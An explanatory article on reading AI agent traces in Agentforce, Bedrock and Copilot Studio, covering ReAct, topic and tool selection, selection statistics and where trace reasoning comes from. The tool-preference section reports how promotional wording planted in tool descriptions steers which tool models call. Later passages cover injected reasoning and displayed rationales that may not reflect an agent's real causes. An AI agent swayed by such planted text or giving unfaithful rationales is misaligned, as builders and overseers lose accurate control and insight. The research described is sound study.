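# Tracing the planning steps of AI agents: topic selection, reasoning and API calls, and what the traces reveal

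## What an agent's trace contains

An AI agent is a program that uses a language model to decide what to do next and calls other software to do it. A shop might use one to answer questions about deliveries. Many platforms for building agents keep a trace of each request, a step-by-step record of the model's inputs and outputs, the other programs the agent called, and what those programs returned. Builders, the people who configure, test and repair agents, open the trace when an agent gives a wrong answer or does something nobody asked for.

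The language model at the centre of an agent takes in text and produces a likely continuation, one word or fragment of a word at a time. It cannot look up an order or change an address on its own, so the software around it carries out these operations. One part of this software, the planner, sends the model a text containing the user's request and a list of available operations. If the model's output requests an operation, the planner runs it, adds the result to the text and sends everything to the model again. These operations are the agent's actions, which many platforms call tools. An action may be a database query, a stored workflow or an API request, which is a structured message from one program to another requesting data or a change. A tool call is the model's request to run an action, with details such as an order number filled in.

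In Agentforce, Salesforce's agent platform, a builder divides the agent's work into topics, and this division matters for reading the agent's traces. A topic is a named area of work with its own description, permitted actions and instructions written in ordinary sentences ("if the customer has no order number, offer to search by email address"). Salesforce's *Legacy Guide* explains that once the agent has settled on a topic, the software copies that topic's instructions and actions into the model's input, together with the recent conversation. Salesforce warns that the model may not apply the instructions the same way every time, and that a rule which must always hold belongs in code.

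In 2026 Salesforce began calling topics "subagents", a change that its *Refreshed Agentforce Guide Captures a Year of Innovation and Script Success* attributes to industry usage. "Topic" still appears in older screens and diagrams.

### One request through the loop

Suppose a customer of an online shop asks where order 4417 is. The shop's agent has three topics: order support, returns and account access. It picks order support, which has one action for looking up an order and another for changing a delivery address. The model selects the lookup, the planner runs it against the shop's database, and the model turns the result into a sentence for the customer. A simplified trace of this example has seven lines.

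| Line | Entry | Content |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Request | "Where is my order 4417?" |
| 2 | Topic chosen | Order Support |
| 3 | Actions available | Look Up Order; Change Delivery Address |
| 4 | Reasoning | "The customer wants the status of an order and has given its number. I should look it up." |
| 5 | Action called | Look Up Order, with `{"orderNumber": "4417"}` |
| 6 | Result returned | `{"status": "in transit", "expectedDelivery": "2026-10-09"}` |
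| 7 | Answer | "Your order is on its way and should reach you on Friday, 9 October." |

Lines 4 to 6 are one turn of a loop that engineers describe as reason, act, observe. The model ran three times, first to choose the topic, then to write lines 4 and 5, and finally to write the answer using the result. If the database had found no such order, the model's next output might have been a request for the customer to check the number, or a call for some other action. The loop has no fixed length and stops when the model produces a reply without a tool call.

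Some lines in a real trace record steps the model did not choose. Suppose the shop wants its agent to apologise when an order is late, a case that Salesforce's *Build With Confidence* works through. The builder can write this as an instruction, and the model then has to work out what counts as late, whether this order qualifies and how to apologise. Or the builder can write a coded step, in which the program checks whether the order is late and adds the request for an apology to the model's input only if it is. The trace of the second version contains a lateness check that looks much like the lookup in line 5, but it would be a mistake to ask why the model decided to run it, because ordinary program logic put it there.

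### From a research prompt to a builder's screen

This form of the loop goes back to *ReAct* (Yao, Zhao and colleagues, 2022), a prompting method that combined two lines of work researchers had mostly kept separate. One got models to reason in words before answering, and the other got them to pick actions in an environment such as a game or a website. At step $t$, the agent has a context $c_t$, which holds everything it has observed and done so far, and it chooses an action from a set $A$. ReAct enlarges this set to $A \cup L$, where $L$ is the space of language. Choosing from $L$ means writing a sentence, which the paper calls a thought. A thought doesn't affect the outside world or produce an observation, so it only adds to the context, giving $c_{t+1} = (c_t, \text{thought})$.

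Line 4 of the order trace is a thought in this sense. It does not change the shop's database. If it affects the outcome, it does so because the model reads it while writing line 5.

To test whether thoughts help, Yao and colleagues gave PaLM-540B, a large Google model, a few worked examples in which people had typed out their thoughts between actions. They then repeated the tests with the thoughts removed from the examples. In ALFWorld, a text game of household chores, the model succeeded in 71% of games using the best prompt with thoughts and 45% using the best prompt without them. On WebShop, a simulated shopping site, it succeeded 40% of the time with thoughts and 30% without. The difference was much smaller on HotpotQA, whose questions require facts from more than one Wikipedia passage. The model answered 27.4% of them correctly with thoughts and actions, 25.7% with actions alone, and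 29.4% with reasoning but no actions.

The paper also claimed that because the thoughts are in plain language, people can inspect them "to understand the decision basis of model actions". The evidence for this was weaker. Yao and colleagues read a sample of HotpotQA runs and found sound reasoning and facts in 94% of the correct ones. That figure measures whether the thoughts were accurate, not whether they influenced the actions that followed. More relevantly, they reported that a person could redirect the agent by editing a thought partway through a task, which suggests that the thoughts have some influence on its actions.

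*On the Brittle Foundations of ReAct Prompting for Agentic Large Language Models* (2024) disputes the explanation of the gains. Its experiments traced success on tasks such as ALFWorld to how closely the worked examples resembled the task, not to the mixing of thoughts with actions. If that is right, a sensible thought followed by a sensible action, as in lines 4 and 5, is weak evidence that the thought produced the action. The dispute concerns models that picked up the format from a few examples in the prompt, so it does not settle whether the same is true of models that learned to reason in training.

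Companies adopted the loop anyway and let builders see the reasoning it produced. AWS, Amazon's cloud business, told builders that the prompt behind its Bedrock agents drew on ReAct, and that they could view the reasoning by selecting "Show trace" in the test window. Salesforce's earlier assistant, Einstein Copilot, wrote out a complete plan and then executed it action by action, and the user could not redirect a plan that was wrong from the start. Salesforce's *How the Atlas Reasoning Engine Powers Agentforce* describes the switch to a ReAct-style loop, run by software called Atlas. The new design also prompts the model to give reasons for the actions it selects, and shows them to the builder by default.

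They appear in a panel called Plan Tracer, in the middle of the screen in Salesforce's original builder. Salesforce's *6 Tips To Help You Troubleshoot Agentforce With Confidence* names four things that a builder can find there:

- the topic the agent chose
- the actions available under that topic
- the actions the agent chose
- the inputs and outputs of those actions in JSON, a text format of labelled values like the ones in curly brackets above

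Lines 2, 3, 5 and 6 of the order trace cover all four. A trace can also contain the agent's reasoning. In Salesforce's training unit *Customize Agent Topics*, a fictional builder at an events company tells his new agent that he would like to talk to an event planner, and it offers to connect him to a service agent. He rewrites the description and instructions of the responsible topic and tries again. This time the agent replies that no planner is free and offers to open a case for the events team. Plan Tracer displays his request, the topic, and the reasoning behind the reply.

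Salesforce released a second agent builder in December 2025 and still runs the first. The newer one offers more to inspect. Salesforce's *Agent Script Decoded* (2026) describes a summary panel that lists the input, the reasoning, any change of topic, the actions and an evaluation of the output. A Trace tab below it adds timings, the values of stored variables and the prompt the software assembled and sent to the model. Including the prompt is a real improvement because it lets developers see what information the model was given. Other vendors have similar displays. Microsoft's *Review agent activity*, for example, describes a visual map of an agent's inputs, decisions and outputs.

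### Events and reasons

A trace contains both records of events and accounts of reasons. In the order example, lines 5 and 6 record that the agent called Look Up Order with the number 4417 and received a status and a date. The shop can check these lines against its database's own log, which shows whether such a query arrived and what it returned. Line 4 is an account of the agent's reasons, and there is no second log to check it against, because the model's computation consists of a very large number of arithmetic operations, none of which records that the order number decided the choice.

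Salesforce's *AgentLens* (2026), a post about a tool for viewing traces, lists what Agentforce captures: routing between topics, calls to the model, calls to tools, and changes to variables. All of these are events. Amazon's format also records reasoning, in a separate field. AWS's *OrchestrationTrace* has one field for the call, another for the observation that came back, and a third for the rationale, which AWS's *Rationale* defines as reasoning that the agent uses "to justify" the call. "Justify" is a fitting word, because a justification can be sound and still have played no part in the choice, as when a manager hires a friend and afterwards points to the friend's qualifications.

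The trace can record that the model wrote the two sentences in line 4 as reliably as it records the lookup. Whether those sentences give the actual reason for the lookup is a separate question, and it is harder to answer when the words come from somewhere other than the model's own output at that step. For example, Salesforce's *Preview and Debug an Agent (Beta)* describes a preview tool for developers that shows "AI-generated explanations" beside the raw messages.

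Event records also need careful reading. The same preview tool has a simulated mode, in which no action runs and a language model generates a result from the builder's descriptions. In that mode, a trace of the order example would record line 6 accurately, but the delivery date in it would be made up.

### What the vendors claim

Salesforce and Google both say their traces show why an agent acted as it did. Salesforce's *Discover the Atlas Reasoning Engine* lists "visible reasoning" among the engine's main concepts and says Atlas shares "the reasoning behind why it acted a certain way" so that administrators can review decisions and prevent errors. In its November 2025 announcement of new monitoring tools, Salesforce promised to reveal "exactly how agents make decisions" and to help businesses understand why an agent behaved as it did. Google Cloud tells builders that a trace lets them see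 "exactly why an agent made a specific decision". AWS's *Track agent's step-by-step reasoning process using trace* is milder, saying that the trace helps a builder follow the reasoning that leads the agent to its response, but this still assumes that the displayed reasoning led to the response.

An executive at one customer, the accounting firm 1-800Accountant, repeated the claim in Salesforce's announcement, saying that the tools let the firm understand how decisions are made along the way. The firm expects agents to handle 90% of its incoming service requests on their own. Neither Salesforce nor Google reports testing the claim in these documents.

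Google argues that a complete timeline can explain failures that isolated measurements, such as an error count, often cannot, because agents choose their tools and path as they go and the choice can differ from run to run. This is sound for one sense of "why". The customer heard "Friday" because the lookup returned 9 October. If that date was wrong, the fault lies in the database or the lookup, and a builder can establish this from lines 5 to 7 without reading any of the reasoning. This sort of explanation requires only a factual record of model inputs, responses and tool calls, which is how Google describes the trace.

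The other sense concerns why the model chose to request the lookup immediately instead of first asking the customer for an email address. The reason given in line 4 is that the customer had provided the order number. But other parts of the model's input could also explain the choice. An instruction may have favoured the lookup, the name "Look Up Order" may have resembled the request, or the only alternative on the list may have been plainly unsuitable. A trace that includes the full prompt contains all of these possible causes but doesn't show which of them affected the choice. Salesforce's troubleshooting advice for a wrongly chosen action also focuses on this material. It recommends checking the descriptions and instructions and looking for two actions that are too similar, but doesn't mention the displayed reasoning.

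## How the agent picks a topic and an action

In the order trace, line 2 records the topic the agent chose, and line 5 records the action. For each choice, ordinary program logic first shortened a list of candidates, and the model then picked from those that were left.

### Selection in Salesforce's original engine

Salesforce's *Doomprompting Won’t Get You Predictable AI Agents* describes how the first version of Atlas chooses a topic and an action. When a request arrives, Atlas filters the topics and sends those that pass to the model. The filter can depend on the agent's variables, which are stored values such as whether the customer has logged in. The model picks the topic that best matches what the user wants, and this "focus topic" guides the conversation from there. Atlas then filters that topic's actions in the same way and asks the model for the next step, which begins the reason,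 act, observe loop.

Suppose the shop offers its account access topic only to customers who have logged in. If a guest asked about order 4417, the model would not receive that topic, so it would choose between order support and returns.

In symbols, let $T$ be the set of all topics and $v$ the current values of the variables. The filter leaves a candidate set $C \subseteq T$. The model then picks one topic $t^*$ from $C$, and the probability that it picks a given topic $t$ is

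$$p(t \mid r, h, D),$$

where $r$ is the request, $h$ the conversation history and $D$ the descriptions of all the topics in $C$. The same $v$ always produces the same $C$, but the model's pick can vary between runs on identical input. Because $D$ contains every candidate's description, rewriting one topic's description can change how often the agent picks any of the others.

The choice of an action has the same form, with the focus topic's instructions and action descriptions in place of $D$. The model receives only the focus topic's actions, so the probabilities of the two choices multiply. If the agent picks order support in 90% of runs and the lookup in 95% of those, it makes the right first call in about 86% of all runs. The trace also shows which choice was wrong. If the agent picked returns by mistake, line 3 will not list Look Up Order, and the agent cannot call it. If line 3 lists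 the lookup but the agent called something else, it picked the right topic but the wrong action.

Builders could write the filters, descriptions and instructions, but they could not change how the model classified a request, insert a check between the choice of topic and the work on it, or force one action to follow another. The process was also slow. According to Salesforce's guide for software architects, even a simple exchange takes at least three model calls, as in the order trace, and a task with several steps takes five or more.

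### Which platforms record the probability

Before a language model produces a word or word fragment (a token), it computes a probability for every token it could produce. Something close to $p$ therefore exists when the agent picks a topic, and a builder would like to know it. If the agent picks the returns topic for a question about a late parcel, the probability of that choice may have been 90%, because of a badly written description, or only 2%. The trace looks the same in both cases. It contains $t^*$ and, if it includes the prompt, the candidates, but it doesn't contain $p$.

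In Amazon Bedrock, a supervisor agent can pass a request to one of several collaborator agents, and a routing classifier picks which one. AWS documents a separate trace entry for this step, which includes the prompt, the raw response, a parsed version of the response, token counts, and settings such as the temperature, which controls how random the choice of each token is. AWS doesn't specify what the parsed response contains, but none of the fields it lists is a probability.

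The planner in Microsoft's Copilot Studio often puts several topics and tools into one ordered plan. According to Microsoft, it chooses these components largely by how well their names and descriptions match the request, and names matter most. For a translation request, for example, the planner is more likely to pick a tool called "TranslateText" than one called "Flow1". Where descriptions overlap, the agent may try several components at once. Builders can see the plan in the activity map.

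Copilot Studio may also record a score for the agent's confidence. According to Microsoft's guide to the downloadable transcripts, this score appears with the triggered topic in an entry called IntentRecognition. But the guide lists the planner's reasoning and planned steps separately, and Microsoft's *Work with conversation transcripts* defines IntentRecognition only as the user triggering a topic. The score may therefore come from the older method of matching requests to topics.

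Older chatbot platforms do record scores. Google's Dialogflow gives each potential intent, or category of request, a confidence score between 0 and 1. Google Cloud's *Intent matching* says Dialogflow returns the highest-scoring intent if its score reaches a threshold. Output from the newer Dialogflow CX, published by the software company Cyara, also lists alternative intents with their scores. That is the closest any of these platforms comes to recording $p$ for each candidate, but the scores don't measure how often an intent is selected. An intent that scores 0.6 always beats one that scores 0.5. Google Cloud's *Dialogflow CX V3 API* also says the score for the same words can change when the model is retrained.

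Teams that run their own model can read the token probabilities directly. NVIDIA's troubleshooting guide for its Dynamo model server shows how to request token log-probabilities and retrieve the raw tokens behind a tool call. Customers of a hosted model can see the probabilities only if the provider's API returns them. In a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, *Can I use logprobs & function calling at the same time*, users reported that the API returned no token probabilities when a request included a function to call.

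In Agentforce, $p$ has become easier to record. Salesforce's *How We Cut Inference Spend by Right-Sizing Our Models* describes a small model called HyperClassifier, which now routes requests by default in the company's templates for service and employee agents and can choose among up to 200 labels. Pentyala and Zhu explain in *Solving Real-Time AI Classification for Agentforce* that each candidate topic has its own special token, and the model outputs exactly one of these tokens instead of the topic's name. The probability of a topic is then the probability of a single token, so the software could store one number per candidate, but the trace contents that Salesforce lists include no such number. A one-token answer also can't include reasons, so any explanation displayed beside the chosen topic must come from elsewhere.

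Pentyala and Zhu report that HyperClassifier is 1–2% more accurate than the baseline models. They could not get human labels at the scale they needed, so they used the consensus of several advanced AI models as the benchmark. The figure therefore measures agreement with other models about the right topic, and all of them could misread a badly written description in the same way.

### Coded steps and hidden actions

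Salesforce responded to unpredictable choices by letting builders take some of them away from the model. Builders do this in Agent Script, a language that combines coded steps and instructions for the model in one file. It was still in pilot when *Introducing Hybrid Reasoning with Agent Script* (Winkelmeyer, 2025) presented it in October 2025, and Salesforce dates the general release of the new design to February 2026. A compiler turns the script into a graph. Atlas then moves through the graph, running some nodes as ordinary code and calling the model only at nodes that contain prompt instructions. Winkelmeyer's scripts still use the word `topic` for a subagent.

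An action in a script is certain to execute every time only if a run command in a coded block calls it. In Winkelmeyer's example, the text of a weather topic tells the model to call the forecast action, but the model can still fail to do so. The script also gives the model two transitions to other topics, each with a description, in the same way that it gives the model actions. The model can therefore change topics in the middle of a conversation by choosing a tool, as it does when it chooses an action.

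Each topic has three blocks. Code in `before_reasoning` runs before the model receives any input, the `reasoning` block can mix code with instructions for the model, and code in `after_reasoning` runs once the model has responded. Salesforce calls one pass through the blocks a parse. A parse begins when the agent enters the topic, after every tool call, and whenever the user sends a new message. If the agent calls two tools after a single message, the same opening check can appear three times in the trace, and a builder may think the agent is stuck.

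The closing block, `after_reasoning`, does not always run. If the builder has marked an action's output as displayable, Atlas leaves the loop as soon as the model selects that output for display, and skips the block. Salesforce advises moving any code that must run to the opening block of the next topic.

Builders can also hide an action until a condition holds by attaching an `available when` clause to it. While the condition is false, Atlas leaves the action off the list it sends to the model, so the model cannot call it, whatever the user types. An instruction not to call the action would only make the call less likely.

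These gates can cause a fault that Salesforce calls an action loop. Atlas does not withdraw an action after the model has called it. Suppose a shop's product search is available whenever the variable `interest` is not empty. A customer mentions shoes, the model calls the search, and at the next parse the variable still holds "shoes". Without an instruction to stop, the model may run the search again on every parse. The trace will then show the same action with the same input repeatedly. The cause is partly that the builder left the search available, although the repetition looks like a failure of the model's judgement. The builder can fix this by clearing the variable after the search, or by adding a second one, such as `has_run`, that closes the gate after the first call.

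In Salesforce's longest example, a bank transfer, the agent collects a source account, a destination account and an amount. Code checks that all three are present and that the amount is above zero, compares the amount with a limit, then fetches the balance and checks that it covers the transfer. A variable called `validation_passed` starts as false and is set back to false whenever a check fails. The action `execute_transfer` is available only when that variable is true. The model handles the conversation with the customer. If the amount is over the limit, for example, it can offer to send the maximum, split the payment or refer the customer to support.

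Suppose a customer asks to move €6,000 and the limit is €5,000. The trace would show the amount, the limit, `validation_passed` set to false, and no `execute_transfer` among the available actions. Together with the script, this fully explains why the transfer didn't go through. Anyone can repeat the comparison and get the same result. They can also see that the transfer would have gone through if the amount had been €5,000 or less and the account had held enough money.

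The model's choice of topic can't be calculated from a rule. Suppose another customer writes "Can you sort out the rent?" and the agent picks the topic for bill payments instead of the one for transfers. The trace can contain the request, both topic descriptions and the chosen topic, but the descriptions are not such a rule, and a second run on the same input may pick transfers. Even if every run picked bill payments, the cause would be as unclear from the trace as it was for the order lookup.

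A trace explains a coded step only from its inputs onward. The limit check uses whatever number is stored as the amount. If the model misread "600" in the conversation and stored 6,000, the trace would correctly explain why the transfer was refused, even though nobody had requested that amount. For a similar reason, Salesforce tells builders never to let the model set the variable that opens a gate. The new engine still leaves many choices to a model. Salesforce lists eight points at which the engine can call one, including topic selection, although it can skip the full call there when the match is unambiguous.

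### What sways a model's choice

Researchers can find out which parts of the input affect a choice by changing one part and repeating the run. They have mostly done this with tools, not topics. The results should carry over to some extent, because in both cases a model picks from a list of names and descriptions.

In *Tool Preferences in Agentic LLMs Are Unreliable* (originally titled *Gaming Tool Preferences in Agentic LLMs*), Faghih, Wang and colleagues (2025) took 258 requests from a public test of tool calling, each with one suitable tool. They added a copy of that tool, so that the model had two to choose from, and counted how often it used each one correctly. When both tools had the same description, GPT-4.1 used the first-listed one in 80.2% of cases and the other in 13.6%.

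They then edited one copy's description and ran every request with the copies in both orders to cancel out the effect of position. One edit added a sentence saying that the tool was the most effective function for the purpose and that the model should call it whenever possible. GPT-4.1 used the edited copy in 78.3% of cases and the original in 10.5%. Claiming that the function was "actively maintained" also had a large effect (79.7% against 18.6%), while adding an example of its use had a small one (47.3% against 41.9%). Both copies did exactly the same thing, so differences in function can't explain these gaps.

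Blankenstein, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *BiasBusters*, looked for preferences among real tools that nobody had doctored. They assembled ten groups of five interchangeable APIs, with 100 requests for each group, and ran each request five times, rotating the list so that every API came first once. Their measure of bias is

$$\delta = \frac{1}{2}\sum_{i=1}^{K}\left|P_i - \frac{1}{K}\right|,$$

where $K$ is the number of APIs in the group and $P_i$ the share of requests that went to API $i$. It gives the fraction of choices that would have to move to make the shares equal. With five APIs, $\delta$ is 0 when the shares are equal and 0.8 when one API gets everything. The seven models they compared averaged between 0.25 and 0.37. The same calculation for positions in the list gave 0.17 to 0.50.

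An API's share of the requests in its group depended most on how similar its description was to the request, but a linear model using all seven features that Blankenstein and colleagues measured explained less than 40% of the variation. They also trained a small model, Qwen3-8B, on about 3.5 million more tokens of text full of one API's metadata, and that API's share rose from 0.6% to 12.8%. The prompts were the same before and after, and no trace could contain the training, so a builder comparing two traces would see that the choice had changed but not why.

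The models in this study wrote brief reasoning before each call, but this did not remove the bias. After a preliminary look at the reasoning, Blankenstein and colleagues thought that the models often gave no explicit reason for picking one API over the others.

The proposed remedy is to have a second model list the APIs that can handle the request, and then have ordinary code pick one at random. The second model almost never listed an unsuitable API, but it missed about 11% of the suitable ones.

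These experiments used models that are now old. In *Advertising to Agents*, Wang (2026) tested two small recent models, GPT-5.4-nano and GPT-5.4-mini, at temperature 0, with the hypotheses and analysis fixed in advance. Adding four kinds of uncheckable praise to a tool's description raised its share of choices by 44 percentage points for nano and 43 for mini. When the listings were identical, both models chose the first tool 72 percentage points more often than the second. The order effect can also reverse, as in an earlier exploratory run where Claude Sonnet 4.6 chose the first of two neutral listings in only 21% of trials. Wang describes the main results as provisional until blind ratings of the praise phrases are complete.

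In an analysis that Wang added after seeing the data, praise also led models to choose tools that could not do the job. When the unsuitable tool had a numeric limit too low for the task, such as a cap on recipients, Nano picked it in 16% of trials without praise and 51% with it. When the unsuitable tool covered the wrong region or language, neither model picked it in the main trials, with or without praise.

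The most detailed study is also the latest. Li, Qiao and Gao (2026), in *Which Metadata Matters for LLM Tool Selection in MCP*, tested five models on tools in the format of the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting models to tools. The tasks were ordinary ones such as sending an email or placing an order. In each comparison the tools differed in exactly one field, which was the server name, the tool name, the description or the parameter schema. The schema sets out the names and structure of the inputs a tool accepts. Li and colleagues modelled the probability that a model picks the tool in position $i$ out of $m$ as

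$$\Pr(Y = i) = \frac{\exp(\beta x_i + \gamma_i)}{\sum_{j=1}^{m}\exp(\beta x_j + \gamma_j)}.$$

Here $x_i$ is 1 if the tool has one version of the field and 0 if it has the other, $\beta$ is the effect of the version, and $\gamma_i$ is the effect of the position. Increasing $\beta$ by 1 multiplies the odds of selection by about 2.7.

When the agent had three tools to choose from, the parameter schema had the largest effect on its choice. Among the schema effects that were clearly different from zero, the median size was 3.82, which multiplies the odds of selection by about 46. The same median for server names was 1.48, which multiplies the odds by about 4. Descriptions that explained the parameters made selection clearly more likely in 21 of 30 comparisons, while tool names had a clear effect in 6 of 29.

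Very small details in a tool's schema affected which tool the models chose. When an email tool's input was named `recipient_id` instead of `to`, the five models chose that tool over an otherwise identical one in only 1% to 10% of trials. When the input was named `receiver`, they chose it in 35% to 51%. Li and colleagues suggest that `recipient_id` looks like a field for an internal identifier, while the requests gave an email address. They observed only the models' choices, though, and describe this as an interpretation of behaviour. They also switched off the models' reasoning where they could, so the figures may not hold for agents that reason at length before a call.

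Blankenstein and colleagues found that parameters were the least influential part of a listing. The two results are compatible, because Blankenstein and colleagues scrambled only the parameter descriptions and left names such as `to` in place. Both studies fit badly with Microsoft's advice that names matter most. Blankenstein and colleagues found that replacing tool names with random strings changed the choices less than scrambling the tool descriptions did. Microsoft could still be right about its own planner, which has a different prompt and perhaps a different model, but it gives no figures to support the advice.

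Wording and order have less influence when only one candidate suits the request. In one test by Li and colleagues, the requests asked the agent to copy someone in on an email, and only one of the tools had a field for that. All five models picked that tool every time, even when it came second. In Wang's trials, list order made no difference to nano's choice when one tool covered the wrong region. Wording and order matter most when two candidates both look suitable, as they do when a builder has written overlapping topics.

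### Testing an edit by rerunning the request

In the online shop example, with invented descriptions, order support "handles questions and problems with orders, including damaged goods", and returns "handles returns, exchanges and refunds". A customer writes, "My lamp arrived broken. What can I do?" The builder wants this to go to returns, but the trace shows that the agent picked order support. The builder rewrites the returns description and tries the request once more, and the agent picks returns.

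One successful retry after an edit is weak evidence that the edit worked. If the agent was already picking the returns topic in 60% of runs, the retry had a 60% chance of succeeding even if the edit did nothing. The builder needs to know the selection rate before and after the edit, and can estimate both by repeating the request.

Suppose the original descriptions send the request to returns in 12 of 20 runs. The first edit adds "including broken items" to the returns description, and the count rises to 16 of 20. The second edit also deletes "including damaged goods" from order support, so that the descriptions no longer overlap, and the count reaches 19. A range for each rate comes from the Wilson interval, a standard formula that works reasonably well for small samples:

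$$\frac{\hat p + \dfrac{z^2}{2n} \pm z\sqrt{\dfrac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n} + \dfrac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1 + \dfrac{z^2}{n}},$$

where $\hat p$ is the observed rate, $n$ the number of runs and $z = 1.96$ for 95% confidence.

| Descriptions | Runs that picked returns | Rate (95% interval) | Change from original (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 12 of 20 | 60% (39% to 78%) | |
| First edit | 16 of 20 | 80% (58% to 92%) | +20 points (−8 to +44) |
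| Second edit | 19 of 20 | 95% (76% to 99%) | +35 points (+9 to +57) |

The last column uses Newcombe's method, which combines the two Wilson intervals and which Wang also used for some comparisons. If $\hat p_1$ is the original rate, with upper limit $u_1$, and $\hat p_2$ the new rate, with lower limit $l_2$, the lower end of the change is

$$(\hat p_2 - \hat p_1) - \sqrt{(\hat p_2 - l_2)^2 + (u_1 - \hat p_1)^2}.$$

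The upper end is the mirror image, with plus signs and the opposite limits.

The first edit looks like an improvement, but its interval includes zero, so 20 runs are too few to rule out that it did nothing. With 200 runs before and after, the same two rates would give an interval of +11 to +29 points, and the builder could be fairly confident that the edit had worked. The second edit's interval excludes zero with only 20 runs because its effect is larger.

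The calculation assumes that nothing else changed between the two sets of runs. Each run should start a new conversation, with the topics in the same order. It also helps to alternate between the old and new descriptions instead of running the two sets a week apart, because providers sometimes replace a model without notice. This happened to Blankenstein and colleagues. DeepSeek's choices varied unusually widely between their runs, and the company had updated the model before one of them.

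Rerunning a request is also useful only if the choice is partly random. If the router always takes the highest-scoring label, 20 identical requests will produce 20 identical choices, and the builder won't learn how it would label a message from a customer who writes "the lamp you sent is cracked". In that case it's better to test 20 different wordings. Wang, who worked at temperature 0, likewise used 20 variants for each type of tool and showed each pair of tools in both orders.

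The edit may also have changed which topic the agent picks for other requests. Order support no longer mentions damaged goods, so a customer who asks the courier to redeliver a crushed parcel may now be sent to returns. Before keeping the change, the builder should rerun some requests that used to work, including the one about order 4417.

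## Where the reasoning text in a trace comes from

Line 4 of the order trace gives a reason for the lookup: the customer wants the status of an order and has given its number. A sentence like this can get into a real trace in four ways. The prompt may instruct the model to write a thought before each action. A reasoning model, trained to work through a problem in text before answering, writes a chain of thought without such an instruction. A summariser may have shortened that chain of thought for display. Or the builder may have asked a model to explain the action afterwards.

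| Source | What goes in | What produces the text | Does it exist before the action? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompted thought | The prompt, the conversation and earlier tool results | The agent's own model | Yes, if the format puts the thought first |
| Raw chain of thought | The same | The agent's own model | Yes |
| Reasoning summary | The chain of thought | A summariser | Sometimes, but it plays no part in the model's reasoning |
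| On-demand rationale | A record of the agent's set-up and activity | A model, when the builder asks | No |

Text can influence an action only if the model has it before choosing the action. An explanation the model writes afterwards may still be correct, but it can't have helped cause the action.

### Thoughts that the prompt asks for

ReAct's thoughts belong to the first of these sources. The agent's model writes the thought and the tool call in one output, and it writes that output in order, so each token depends on the tokens before it. Let $c$ be everything in the model's input, $z$ the thought and $a$ the action. If the format puts the thought first, the probability of the pair is

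$$p(z, a \mid c) = p(z \mid c)\, p(a \mid c, z).$$

The thought appears in the term for the action, so a different thought could lead to a different action. If the format puts the action first, the same probability splits the other way:

$$p(a, z \mid c) = p(a \mid c)\, p(z \mid c, a).$$

Here the model writes the tool call before the reason, so the reason can affect later steps but not this one. Both formats could produce the same line 4, and a display that always puts the reasoning above the action would hide which was written first.

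A builder using Amazon Bedrock, whose prompt drew on ReAct, can check where the rationale in a trace came from. The trace has a field called `rawResponse`, which holds the model's unprocessed output. The builder can search this output for the words of the rationale and see whether they come before the tool call. If the words aren't there, other software wrote or changed them. The trace also records whether the builder has replaced the default parser, the code that splits the output into fields.

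Bedrock records another rationale in an earlier step, where the model decides whether the user's input is valid. The format that AWS documents lists the verdict field before the rationale field, but the model may have written the rationale first.

### Raw chains of thought

Teams that run an open-weight model, one that anybody can download, can record its entire chain of thought. OpenAI's *How to handle the raw chain of thought in gpt-oss* explains that the company's open-weight models send their reasoning to a channel called `analysis` and their answers to a channel called `final`, so software can easily separate the two.

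OpenAI asks developers to keep the `analysis` messages in the model's input while the agent is making tool calls, and to drop them from the next request after the model has given its final answer. In the order example, the model would still have its reasoning about the lookup when it wrote that the parcel should arrive on Friday. If the customer then asked for a new delivery address, the model would no longer have that reasoning. The builder would still see it in the trace, just above the new request, and might assume that the model could see it too.

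Access to the raw text also makes experiments possible. In *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So* (2026), researchers inserted made-up reasoning into a model's thinking section, with instructions to leave an expected item out of the answer. One fragment was an instruction to avoid Einstein because pseudo-scientific groups had misused his name. As the title indicates, reasoning in the thinking section does shape the output, but not every sentence of it necessarily has an effect. A model may settle on an action before it writes any reasoning, even when the reasoning comes first in the text.

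### What OpenAI, Anthropic and Google return

Most agents use hosted models, and the three largest American providers do not show customers the raw chain of thought. OpenAI instead provides a summary if the developer requests one, according to its developer guide, *Reasoning models*. The guide names GPT-5.5 as the main model, but Vercel, which resells access to many models, uses the same summary option in sample code for the newer GPT-6 Astra. Anthropic's *Thinking* states that no setting returns the raw chain of thought, and the company's recent models return no reasoning text by default. Google's *Gemini thinking* says the model generates full thoughts but the API outputs only summaries of them.

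| Company | Raw chain of thought | Summary | Encrypted reasoning | Reason given in the guide |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Withheld | On request; the customer may first have to verify its organisation | On request, for software that stores the conversation itself | None |
| Anthropic | Withheld | On request for recent models; by default up to Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 | In every thinking block | "Preventing misuse" |
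| Google | Withheld | On request | In every thought step | None |

Anthropic doesn't specify what misuse it has in mind. *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Davies and Bearman, 2026) gives two reasons why a developer might keep raw reasoning private: competitors could train their own models on it, and it sometimes contains dangerous information. The second reason fits another feature of Anthropic's API, which may, for safety reasons, replace parts of the reasoning with an encrypted block with no readable text.

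The encrypted copy lets the model resume its reasoning after the agent stops to wait for a tool's result. The agent's software sends the result and the encrypted reasoning to the provider, whose server decrypts the reasoning and puts it back into the model's input. The model therefore works from the original text, while the builder sees at most a summary. Developers using Gemini 3 models must return these encrypted blocks even at the minimal thinking setting, according to Google Cloud's *Thought signatures*.

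This arrangement rules out a useful test. Yao and colleagues could redirect a ReAct agent by editing one of its thoughts, but a developer using Claude, Anthropic's model, can't edit its reasoning this way. The API requires the developer to return the blocks from the latest turn unaltered, and if the readable part of a block was empty, it ignores any text added there. With Anthropic's newest models, the API also checks what came before each block, so it may reject the request if a developer rewrites a tool description in a saved conversation and tries to resume from the middle. The developer can still test the new description by restarting the conversation from the beginning, as with the broken lamp.

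Anthropic says several recent Claude models may refuse a request meant to draw their internal reasoning into the answer. ReAct-style prompts, which ask the model to write out its thoughts, make a similar request, so it's worth checking that an old agent still works after moving it to one of these models.

For selected models, such as GPT-5 Reasoning, Claude Sonnet and Claude Opus, Microsoft's Copilot Studio displays what Microsoft calls the agent's chain of thought. The text appears in the test pane before the agent responds, and later in the activity map, under the heading Reasoning. OpenAI and Anthropic don't give developers the raw chain of thought for their hosted models, so this text is probably a summary, unless Microsoft has special access that its documentation doesn't mention.

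### Empty panels and status reports

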